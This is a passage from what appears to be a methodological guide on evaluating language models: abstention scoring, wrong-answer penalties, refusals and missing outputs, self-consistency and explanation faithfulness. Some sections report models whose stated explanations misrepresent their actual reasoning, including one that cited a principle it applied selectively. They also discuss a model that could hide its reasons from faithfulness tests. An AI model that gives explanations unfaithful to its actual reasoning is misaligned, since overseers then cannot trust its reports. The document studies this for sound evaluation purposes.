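Training or intervention can also improve the two scores by different amounts. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) monitored models as they reasoned about flawed math problems and intervened to encourage abstention. On one set of unanswerable problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from 21% to 74%, while its rate of abstention with a correct reason rose from 19% to 62%. The share of abstentions with a correct reason therefore fell from about 92% to 84%, so the abstention rate alone would slightly overstate the improvement.

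Liu and colleagues kept a third category for outputs that reached the 10,000-token limit without a conclusion. When they interrupted this kind of reasoning and asked for an answer, the model could abstain correctly in more than half of the cases. This supports counting such outputs as abstentions, but it is safer to label them as truncated, because a user would have received no conclusion, and to report the interrupted runs as a separate test.

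*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) uses people as a baseline for the decision to abstain. Participants decided whether a question was answerable, then typed either the answer or the missing information. The researchers scored the decision and the text separately, and analyzed data from 83 people. All the reasoning models they tested abstained less accurately than the participants, even with a prompt that warned of missing information. The comparison covers only the decision, since the judge did not grade the models' reasons for abstaining. It also slightly favors the participants, who could get half of the decisions right by guessing between the two options.

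The opposite failure, in which the reasoning supports abstaining but the model answers anyway, is a case of answer-explanation inconsistency. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured its frequency in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. On questions with missing information, one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model identified the problem in its reasoning 45.3% of the time but abstained only 18.6% of the time. In a hand check of 200 abstentions, the reasoning had identified the problem every time, so in roughly 27% of responses to these questions, the model identified the problem and still gave an answer.

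A consistency judge could easily pass these responses because the model often fills the gap with an assumption and then derives its answer correctly from it, so the last few steps support the answer. The judge's instructions should specify whether an unsupported assumption counts as a contradiction.

Gu and colleagues nearly closed the gap by training the model to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. Recognition rose to 88.7% and abstention to 88.5%. But the model now answered only 92.4% of complete questions, and its share of correct answers on them fell from 91.8% to 86.8%.

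### Penalizing wrong answers

If abstentions and wrong answers both score 0, a model gains by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. The usual remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −p, and an abstention 0. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns on average

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−p) = c(1 + p) − p

Answering scores higher on average than abstaining, which scores 0, when c is greater than p / (1 + p). That threshold is 50% confidence when p = 1 and 75% when p = 3. A model that is 60% confident would average 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 by answering when p = 1, but 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 when p = 3, so it should abstain in the second case.

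The penalty can decide which of two models scores higher. Suppose Model X answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while Model Y answers 50 of them and gets 45 right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, p = 0 | Score, p = 1 | Score, p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Y | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

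X leads only if p is below about 0.43. With p = 3, even a model that never answers scores higher than X.

The rule rewards correct answers and abstaining on questions the model would probably get wrong. It doesn't reward giving good reasons or repeating the same answer, so it can't replace a consistency score. It also doesn't measure confidence precisely. With p = 3, a model should answer whether its confidence is 76% or 99%. The prompt has to state the penalty so that the model can adjust how cautiously it answers.

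The size of the penalty should follow the cost of an error:

p = (value of abstaining − value of a wrong answer) / (value of a right answer − value of abstaining)

If a right answer saves a user 10 minutes, a wrong one takes 30 minutes to correct, and an abstention neither saves nor loses time, then p = 30 / 10 = 3. If the user instead loses 2 minutes whenever the model abstains, p = 28 / 12, or about 2.3, and the threshold falls from 75% to 70%. For trivia, where a wrong answer does little harm, a penalty below 1 may be enough. An evaluator who doesn't know how each outcome affects users can report the scores for several values of p.

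Including unanswerable items raises the threshold for answering if abstaining on them earns +1. Let u be the model's estimate of the chance that an item is unanswerable. Abstaining earns u on average, so answering is worthwhile only when c exceeds (p + u) / (1 + p). With p = 1 and u = 20%, the threshold rises from 50% to 60%. Scoring the two kinds of item separately makes the results easier to interpret, but a model that can't tell them apart still faces the same choice.

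Some training rewards penalize abstaining more than answering wrongly. On answerable questions, Gu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues give +1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. If the model knows that a question is answerable, guessing is better than abstaining, however small the chance of being right.

The −1 penalty is there because the same training also includes unanswerable questions, where abstaining earns a reward, and the model may start to abstain too much. Without the penalty, Abstain-R1 abstained on 36.2% of answerable questions and got 46.1% right. With it, the figures were 20.4% and 57.2%, but abstention on unanswerable questions also fell, from 82.4% to 68.1%. That trade-off may be acceptable in training, but grading a finished model this way would score a false answer above an honest "I don't know."

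### A rate based on questions not answered correctly

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) uses the p = 1 rule in AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The net score runs from −100 to 100. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, treats these as questions the model does not know the answer to, so the rate measures how often the model guesses instead of abstaining.

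It would be easy to misread a rate of, say, 59% as meaning that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. How many are wrong depends on its accuracy, as these two hypothetical cases with 1,000 questions show:

| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 295 | 205 | 59% | 37% | 20.5 |
| 800 | 118 | 82 | 59% | 13% | 68.2 |

A model with a higher rate can give fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 100, while another answers 400 correctly, guesses wrongly on 120 and abstains on 480. The first has a rate of 100% and the second a rate of 20%, but the second gives more wrong answers. The rate is useful for comparing how models behave when they don't have the right answer. The share of given answers that are wrong is a better measure of the risk that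 a particular answer is wrong.

Changing the questions can also affect the two scores differently. For version 1.1, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, which lowered most models' net scores. Removing questions that a model had answered correctly lowers its net score but doesn't change its hallucination rate, because the denominator of that rate excludes correct answers.

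### Outputs removed before scoring

Many evaluators remove refusals and unreadable outputs before computing scores. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested ten models on 626 assessments of bias in clinical trials. A model answers detailed questions about a trial, rates the risk of bias in five areas and then gives an overall rating. An assessment is fully consistent if, under the official rules, the area ratings follow from the answers and the overall rating follows from the area ratings. This is a structured form of answer-explanation consistency.

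The program retries malformed outputs and computes consistency only on those it can parse. The number of parsed outputs ranges from 554 to 626 per model, and the model with the best score has the fewest.

| Model | Parsed | Fully consistent | Share of parsed | Share of all 626 | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 554 | 250 | 45.1% | 39.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 625 | 240 | 38.4% | 38.3% | 38.5% |

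Huang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude malformed outputs. Several models scored close to zero, and the exclusion shows that formatting was not the cause. But it also widens Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead from 1.6 points to 6.7, so the size of that lead is much less certain than the model's first place. Gemini would stay ahead even if all 72 of its missing assessments were inconsistent.

Removing refusals can hide a difference between groups. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, a study of tests for nationality bias in language models, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) collected 720 responses from three small models to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 produced all 154 refusals. In one dataset, which asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting someone a room, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60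 about Americans. In the other, which asked what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Removing refusals, as is usual, would leave only two of its responses about North Koreans in the second dataset.

Putting the refusals back did not solve the problem. Kashif and colleagues ran seven bias-scoring tools on the full set, and none identified the difference in refusals. Most of the tools that could distinguish between responses scored a polite refusal as unbiased. With Llama 3.1 as the judge, responses to the first dataset's prompts about North Koreans were 2.38 times as likely to count as biased as those about Americans when refusals were left out, and 2.03 times as likely when they were included. Including refusals therefore made the model's treatment of North Koreans look better, even though it refused prompts about them more often. One word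 list showed a larger gap, but only because it contained the word "can," which the program found in "I can't."

The same thing can happen in a consistency test. If a model refuses more often under one wording or for one group, dropping the refusals hides the difference, as it could for the medical passages in *JudgeSense*. Counting the refusals as matching answers can make the difference show up as higher agreement. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias score for completed responses. They also suggest a third category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer, which were more common for prompts about Americans.

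Separate rates are only as accurate as the program that detects refusals. The original filter looked for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals that used a curly one, all in response to prompts about North Koreans. In the second dataset, this error made the model appear to refuse those prompts 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, when the correct figure was 1.76. The study doesn't establish why the refusals were uneven, and the cause may be caution about sanctions rather than bias against North Koreans.

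## What consistency does not show even when every item is explained

If a model explains every item and no output is blank, refused or unreadable, the explanation rate is 100% and the missingness bounds meet at a single number. Missing explanations therefore add no uncertainty to the consistency score. A high score is still only some evidence that the answers are right and the explanations useful, because a model can make the same mistake every time, and an explanation can support an answer even if the reader learns nothing from it.

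### When consistency is a good sign

Models tend to agree with themselves more when they are right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had eight open-weight models each answer 1,171 math, science and general-knowledge problems eight times. AUROC measures how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means agreement is no better than chance at telling them apart. For two Qwen3 models, AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 on the math benchmark MATH-500 and between 0.81 and 0.89 on the other four benchmarks.

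Agreement is a weaker sign that an answer is right when a model guesses a lot. On GPQA-Diamond's four-option science questions, Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% right, and the AUROC for agreement was only 0.605. A model that knows 18% of the answers and guesses the rest would also get about 38.6%, and more than half of its right answers would be luck. No signal from the model's outputs can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so Althoubi calculates that no such signal could have exceeded an AUROC of 0.735.

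Answer agreement follows a similar pattern on a law-school admission test. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models, none of them current, 1,037 questions from ten past tests, five times each. GPT-5 chose the same option all five times on 92.8% of the questions. Its first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and a majority vote corrected 18 of them. Those 18 must be among the roughly 75 questions on which its samples disagreed. So at least 24% of its first answers were wrong where the samples disagreed, compared with at most about 1% where they were unanimous.

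There is also good evidence that explanations carry information about a model's behavior. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five predictor models then guessed how each model would judge a similar case that differed in one or two details. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

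normalized gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models' gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Much of that benefit doesn't seem to require self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations by other models that had given the same answer, and the gain, originally between 30% and 36%, fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. Any sensible account of why someone would give that answer helps a predictor nearly as much as the model's own explanation.

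Some explanations were badly misleading. For about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not take action when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. A judge of answer-explanation consistency would pass the first output, because the stated principle supports going straight.

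The gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes cases. These figures are averages over questions built mostly from tables of data, so they are weak evidence about free-text answers or about any single explanation.

### Errors that repeat

Majority voting works when a model's wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer can then win with only a few votes. If the wrong answers coincide, the vote confirms the mistake and the agreement score goes up. Althoubi measured how often they coincide by applying the pair formula for answer agreement to the wrong answers alone:

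collision index = [w₁(w₁ − 1) + w₂(w₂ − 1) + …] / [w(w − 1)]

w is the number of wrong samples for a problem, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the numbers of samples with each wrong answer. If five of eight samples are wrong, four with answer C and one with answer A, the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4), or 0.6.

The experiment relied on a useful property of the Qwen3 models, which can run with their written reasoning switched on or off. Althoubi could therefore compare each model with itself, rather than with a different model that had different training. (Each of the two Qwen3 models counts twice among the study's eight, once per mode.) Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons:

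| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | Qwen3 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (math) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (math) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning may remove the easy errors, so the two columns for each model may cover different problems. On MATH-500, the smaller model made at least two errors on 117 problems without reasoning but on only 25 with it. When Althoubi compared only the problems where both modes had at least two errors, the index still rose in all nine cases with enough problems, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before. Individual comparisons are very uncertain, and the on-off result covers only two models, so the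 direction of the effect is better established than its size.

Reasoning is still useful, since it cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. But the remaining errors look more like confident answers, and agreement separated right from wrong slightly less well with reasoning on (0.918 on MATH-500 for the smaller model, compared with 0.952 with reasoning off). Weighting the votes by other signs of confidence did not do significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

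High agreement can also go with a high error rate. Althoubi cites an earlier study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond when more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is approximate because students ran the samples separately and nobody logged the model versions.

Many of the stronger models' errors on law-school questions remain after voting over five samples, but the published counts suggest that Ku overstates how consistent the errors are. Ku reports that when these models missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong option in all five samples. The six models gave about 199 wrong first answers on the 1,037 questions, and voting corrected 79 of them, or 40%. The samples can't have been unanimous in those cases, so at most 60% of the wrong first answers were repeated in all five samples. For GPT-5, the limit is 10 out of 28.

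### Perfect agreement from fixed responses

In the extreme case, a model's answers can agree with each other for reasons that have nothing to do with the question. In *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025) asked seven models 40 cybersecurity interview questions several times each and measured how similarly the answers were worded. Only Meta's OPT and the open model BLOOM, both from 2022, were perfectly consistent, but they came last when the other models judged whether the answers were correct.

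Both models scored 100% because they ran deterministically, which meant the same prompt always produced exactly the same text. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore left them out of the consistency charts as uninformative. Any model that always picked its most likely next word would score about the same, so the perfect scores reflect that setting rather than the model's knowledge.

Empty outputs don't seem to be the cause. The researchers report none, and the OPT replies they quote contain text, though little of it is useful. Asked to explain the CIA triad, the security term for confidentiality, integrity and availability, OPT wrote about the Central Intelligence Agency. Another question was about what to do with an e-card from a friend, and why, and included the words "you have to click on the attachment to get the card." OPT replied that it had to click on the attachment to get the card.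 This repeats the question without justifying the action, so it counts as a missing explanation as well as bad advice. When the researchers asked OPT whether an answer was correct, it usually replied that it was a good question or answered the original question again. They quote none of BLOOM's answers, so it is unclear whether BLOOM did the same.

The judges were other models, which also made mistakes, so the low ranking is not a measured error rate. Two of the six accepted OPT's answer about the intelligence agency. One of those two, from Cohere, praised the answer for explaining confidentiality, integrity and availability, which the answer had not done. Only one model rejected the e-card answer.

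Asking the opposite question is a better way to detect a model that always gives the same answer. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests 39 models that handle images. In three of the tasks, a model judges whether two shapes, maps or cubes match. Each item has four versions: "A matches B," "A differs from B," and the same two statements with A and B swapped. Each "matches" statement is paired with its opposite, and a model that understands them must label the two differently. The contradiction rate is the share of pairs that get the same label. Random guessing gives 50%, and a model that always gives the same label scores 100%.

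Qwen2.5-VL 72B contradicted itself in 100% of pairs on all three tasks. Repeating any one of these questions would still have shown perfect answer agreement. Its accuracy on single statements would have been exactly 50%, since two of the four versions are always true, and that could be mistaken for weak ability. The researchers gave credit only when a model got all four versions right, so it scored zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model in general, contradicted itself in 85% to 90% of pairs, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 10%. A scoring program that recorded blank replies as "no" would also produce a contradiction rate of 100%, so it makes sense to read the raw outputs before attributing the result to the model.

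A low contradiction rate doesn't show that the answers are right. A model that treated every pair of cubes as matching could answer all four versions without contradicting itself. Qwen-VL-Max contradicted itself on only 2.4% of the cube pairs but got all four versions right for just half of the items. A bias toward one verdict would produce figures like these if about half the cubes matched, although other kinds of error could too.

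### Uninformative explanations

On the train item, a model might write "The train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:20, so B." A consistency judge would probably pass this, because the times support the answer. But the explanation repeats times the reader already had and leaves out the subtraction, which is the only step that matters.

The counterfactual test described earlier has the same weakness, because a model that repeats the whole question always mentions the inserted word. The correlation that Siegel and colleagues use instead, called phi-CCT, is a simplified form of an earlier correlational test. An evaluator can compute it from four counts:

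phi = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

- a = answer changed, word mentioned
- b = answer changed, word not mentioned
- c = answer unchanged, word mentioned
- d = answer unchanged, word not mentioned

Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 edits to the questions and 100 of them change the answer. Three models with different habits would score as follows:

| Habit | Mentions when the answer changed | Mentions when it didn't | Counterfactual score | Phi |
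|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the question | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 100% | undefined |
| Repeats it at random, 90% of the time | 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 90% | 0 |
| Mentions some words selectively | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 60% | 0.28 |

The selective model is the only one whose explanations give any information about which words mattered. It ranks first on Phi but last on the counterfactual score.

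The earlier correlational test used the size of the shift in the model's answer probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release. Phi can be computed from the output text alone. Across the settings Siegel and colleagues tried with their 62 models, phi accounted for 92% of the variation in the earlier test's scores, while the mention-only score accounted for 6%.

To compute phi, a program checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word or a form of it, so it misses synonyms and credits explanations that mention the word only to call it irrelevant. It doesn't check whether the explanation makes sense. Each edit adds a single adjective or adverb, so the test can miss a reason that matters but duplicates one already in the question.

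A good score may also reflect plausibility more than self-knowledge. Models that imitated human-written explanations often did about as well as models trained to follow instructions. Siegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may rely on the same words in these tasks. If so, a human-sounding explanation would name the right words without describing what happened inside the model.

### Whether these tests measure faithfulness

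Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests comparing only outputs measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal routes. They support this by running eight existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks. On one task, the scores for Llama 2 7B ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. GPT-2 is the clearest case of this disagreement, because it tends to keep its answer whatever the researchers change, which counts as faithful in one test and unfaithful in another. In the first, researchers add a hint such as "Suggested answer is (A)", and a model passes if it keeps its answer. In the second, they insert a mistake into the written reasoning, and a model passes if its answer changes. GPT-2 scored 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

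The tests disagree, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. At least one may still measure faithfulness, but nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful that could show which, if any, does. The comparison also used only 100 examples per task and models from 2023 or earlier.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a slightly deeper test, CC-SHAP. It hides parts of the input to estimate how much each word contributed to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two patterns. Scores range from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. They say the test still measures self-consistency, because two different internal processes could draw on the same words. They add that even inspecting the processes directly might not settle whether an explanation is faithful, because it is unclear how much the two could differ before the explanation became unfaithful.

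Whether the claim that consistency is at least necessary for faithfulness holds depends on the kind of consistency. If a model guesses B and writes "I guessed," the explanation is faithful, but it would fail a test of answer-explanation consistency because it gives no reason for B.

The deeper disagreement is about what "faithful" should mean. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, which can be measured from outputs alone. This may be enough for someone deciding whether to rely on a model in similar cases, but not for someone worried that a model is hiding its reasons, because a model could behave predictably in every tested case and differently in an untested one. Mayne and colleagues leave open how their results apply to models with an incentive to mislead.

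### Companion measures

The right measure to put beside a consistency score depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Companion measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are correct | Accuracy on all items, and the error rate among unanimous answers | Needs an answer key |
| The reasons are correct | Comparison with expert explanations | Expensive, and experts may not list every valid reason |
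| The explanations are informative | Normalized gain in predicting the model's behavior | Depends on the predictors and on the choice of related cases |
| The explanations are faithful | Several tests of different kinds, such as phi-CCT and CC-SHAP | No known faithful explanations to check them against |

The error rate among unanimous answers matters most when people plan to rely on agreement instead of checking answers. If that rate is high, the collision index can show whether a model's errors tend to fall on the same wrong answer. For yes-or-no questions, the contradiction rate on negated statements is easy to add.

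Ku's study includes a practical way to grade reasons. Each law-school question has five options, and the test's publisher explains why each is right or wrong. A model's written reasoning earns one point for each option it judges correctly and another if it gives the same underlying reason as the publisher. Options it doesn't discuss earn nothing, so skipping an option can't raise the score. Reasoning that led to right answers averaged 0.89 out of 1, and reasoning that led to wrong ones averaged 0.47.

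Those grades contain information that agreement lacks. Ku trained a small model to predict them and used it to pick one of five samples for each of the 77 questions on a newer test. Its picks were right on 49 questions, compared with 43 for majority voting. On nine questions it picked a correct answer that the vote had missed, each time from a sample that agreed with at most one other sample. This was a small pilot on one weak model, and the 6-question gain could be partly luck.

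Normalized gain handles uninformative explanations well. The predictors have already seen the question and the answer, so an explanation that repeats them should add nothing. A blank explanation also adds nothing, as long as the evaluator keeps the item in the average.

It is better to evaluate faithfulness with tests that reward different behavior, so that a model like GPT-2 can't pass them all by never changing its answer. The evaluator can then report each result under the test's name. Phi-CCT can support the claim that explanations mention words more often when those words changed the answer, but none of these tests can establish that the explanations are faithful.

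## Reporting consistency together with missing-explanation counts

A figure such as "95% consistent" doesn't show how many explanations it is based on, so an evaluator has to publish the counts with it. One table can hold the counts, the consistency scores and the accuracy figures.

### A minimal results table

The table below covers Models A and B, the hypothetical models from earlier. The causes, the numbers of answered items and the accuracy figures are invented. Unlike in the earlier example, a few outputs have neither an explanation nor an answer.

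| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items attempted | 200 | 200 |
| Answered | 196 | 190 |
| Explained | 190 (95%) | 40 (20%) |
| No explanation: answer only | 6 | 150 |
| No explanation: refusal | 2 | 3 |
| No explanation: empty output | 1 | 2 |
| No explanation: truncated output | 1 | 5 |
| No explanation: cause unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional consistency (95% interval) | 90.0% (84.9% to 93.5%) | 95.0% (83.5% to 98.6%) |
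| Explained-and-consistent rate (95% interval) | 85.5% (80.0% to 89.7%) | 19.0% (14.2% to 25.0%) |
| Missingness bounds | 85.5% to 90.5% | 19.0% to 99.0% |
| Correct, of all items | 150 / 200 = 75% | 156 / 200 = 78% |
| Correct, of explained items | 145 / 190 = 76% | 36 / 40 = 90% |

A high score can come from very few outputs, so the number of outputs behind it matters. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found an extreme case in an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One scoring program discarded answers it couldn't read. It could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were right, so the model scored 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 gives 0.2%. When the researchers standardized the prompt and the way the program extracted answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. Neither 100.0% nor 0.2% was a good measure of the model's ability, and reporting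 that only 2 of 1,000 answers were readable would have given readers reason to distrust both.

Counts of answered items and explained items need separate rows because an output can have an answer or an explanation without the other. In one test in *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, the researchers removed the images from questions. Models in the GPT-5 family sometimes left the answer field empty and explained that the figure was missing.

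Breaking down missing scores by cause shows which ones come from the model. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, gives a cause for each of the 38 results, out of 7,952, that have no score. An outdated clause in one test item caused 28, unreadable replies caused six, and timeouts or a rate limit caused four. The paper also reports that counting three of the unreadable replies as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 74.3% to 73.7%.

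The table should have a row for cases where the cause is unknown. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, lists every question with a missing output, including 22 for which one model returned a blank answer with no recorded cause. *ReactionBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict reactions to videos, has no complete scores from one model for 24 videos. Its records show that the calls took place, but without the raw responses nobody can tell whether the model, the provider or the parser caused the problem.

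In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgments, 7% of responses had no readable yes or no. The rate was 28% for Qwen3 30B and 22% for Claude Opus 4.6, which tended to write long conditional answers beginning with phrases like "This depends on." Such long answers may well contain reasons, so it would be a mistake to record them as missing explanations.

Missing-explanation counts have to be reported separately for each model, because an overall figure can hide large differences. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) reports that 5.3% of its results could not be scored. Five of the eight models lost no results, while Hermes lost 30.4%, mostly because it kept reaching the token limit.

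In the accuracy rows, Model B is slightly more accurate than Model A, even though it rarely explains its answers. It is right on 90% of the items it explained and on 75% of the rest (120 of 160). The explained items are therefore probably easier, and Model B's 95% consistency on them may not extend to the others.

### Sampling uncertainty and missing explanations

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when a score is near 100%. For a share p of n items,

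interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Model B's 38 out of 40, the simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) would run from 88.2% to an impossible 101.8%.

Model B's interval of 83.5% to 98.6% describes how much its score might vary if the evaluator drew another 40 items of the kind Model B explains. It contains no information about the 160 items without an explanation, because the formula uses only the 40 explained items. If the evaluator had attempted 2,000 items and Model B had still explained only 40, the interval would be the same.

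The missingness bounds, by contrast, describe only these 200 items and ignore the chance involved in choosing them. To account for both missing explanations and the choice of items, the evaluator can take the lower end of the Wilson interval around the lower bound and the upper end of the Wilson interval around the upper bound. This gives 80.0% to 93.8% for Model A and 14.2% to 99.7% for Model B.

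For Model B, nearly all the width comes from missing explanations, but in other studies sampling uncertainty matters more. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares how well models predict individual people's answers when given different background information about them. Under worst-case assumptions about missing answers, the direction of the difference was still clear in 256 of 270 comparisons. When sampling uncertainty was also included, it was clear in only 102.

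If the evaluator runs each item several times, n should still be the number of items. For *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) ran each of 225 scenarios at least 30 times, and the repeated runs of each scenario were nearly identical. They calculate that treating 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5.

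Some consistency tests score a group of outputs together, such as a model's answers to several wordings of one question. One missing output can then remove the whole group. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know when to act on a request and when to ask a question or propose a change first. GPT-OSS-120B hit the token limit on only 185 of 8,640 tasks (2%), but this affected 10% of the groups of six related tasks.

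| GPT-OSS-120B | Truncated outputs count as wrong | Incomplete units excluded | Truncated outputs count as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decisions right | 83.5% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Both decisions in a pair right | 70.1% | 73.0% | 73.4% |
| All six decisions in a group right | 34.9% | 38.7% | 36.5% |

For groups of six, excluding the incomplete groups gives a higher score than the model could have reached if every missing answer had been right. This happens because 120 of the 144 incomplete groups already contained a wrong answer, so excluding them removed certain failures from the score. A score for groups can therefore fall outside the missingness bounds, although conditional consistency for single items always falls within them.

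### Choosing the headline figure

If the claim is about what users receive, the explained-and-consistent rate should be reported first. For example, "Model B gave an explanation that supports its answer for 19% of items" fairly describes what Model B's users receive, though it doesn't mean that the explanations or answers are correct.

A report should lead with conditional consistency if its claim is about the quality of the explanations that a model did give. The same sentence should include the explanation rate, as in "when Model B explained its answer, which it did for 40 of 200 items, the explanation supported the answer 95% of the time." In their study of responsibility and blame, Yu and colleagues published the share of valid outputs for each model, task and prompt for the same reason. They warn against judging a model on agreement alone if it seldom gives a readable answer.

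A claim that one model is more consistent than another across the whole test also depends on the missing explanations, so a report should give the missingness bounds first.

The explained-and-consistent rate is unfair to models whose prompts never asked for reasons, but not to models that are simply concise. When a prompt doesn't ask for reasons, a bare answer is complete, and the evaluator should leave the score blank, as Akimitsu did in the economics experiment. If reasons matter, it is better to ask for them. In that experiment, asking raised the average cost of a correct answer only from 2.8 to 3.1 cents.

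When the prompt asks for reasons, a short explanation such as "14:50 + 2:30 = 17:20, so B" counts as much toward the rate as a full page. The rate does penalize leaving the reasons out, but the evaluator can limit that penalty to the reasoning part of the score. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of how AI agents behave in social games, does this. An agent that gives no rationale gets zero for reasoning but can still earn points for its actions, while one that takes no valid action gets zero for the whole episode.

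It also helps to avoid calling a missing explanation inconsistent. The evaluator can divide all the items into three shares instead:

| | Explanation supports the answer | Explanation doesn't support the answer | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Model B | 19.0% | 1.0% | 80.0% |

For an application that doesn't need explanations, such as a spam filter, accuracy is a better main result to report than any of these figures.

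### Rules to fix before the run

An evaluator who chooses the rules after seeing the results can pick whichever version favors a particular model. The plan should settle four things in advance:

- the scoring rule, including which figure will lead
- the retry rule
- the definition of an explanation, including whether a restated answer counts
- a test of whether the ranking survives other rules

The retry rule can greatly change the explanation rate. If Model B had a 20% chance of explaining any item on each attempt, allowing two retries whenever the explanation was missing would raise its rate from 20% to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model that skips an explanation once is likely to skip it again on the same item. It is reasonable to retry failed calls but not completed outputs that lack reasons. *AusClinBench* kept its unreadable replies instead of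 rerunning them, because they were real model behavior. If evaluators do rerun outputs, they must not use the scores to choose which attempt to keep. Li and colleagues reran truncated outputs with higher token limits but never chose an answer because it was correct.

Published guidance covers parts of this plan. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, describes preregistration as best practice. It recommends keeping full logs, reporting uncertainty, and categorizing failures such as formatting errors and refusals. It also recommends developing prompts and settings on items not used for the final results, which makes sense for parsers and retry rules too. The document doesn't cover how to interpret results.

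Berriche and colleagues propose an "evaluation pipeline card" for each task, which specifies the denominator and the treatment of invalid responses. They also recommend storing raw outputs so that others can rescore them.

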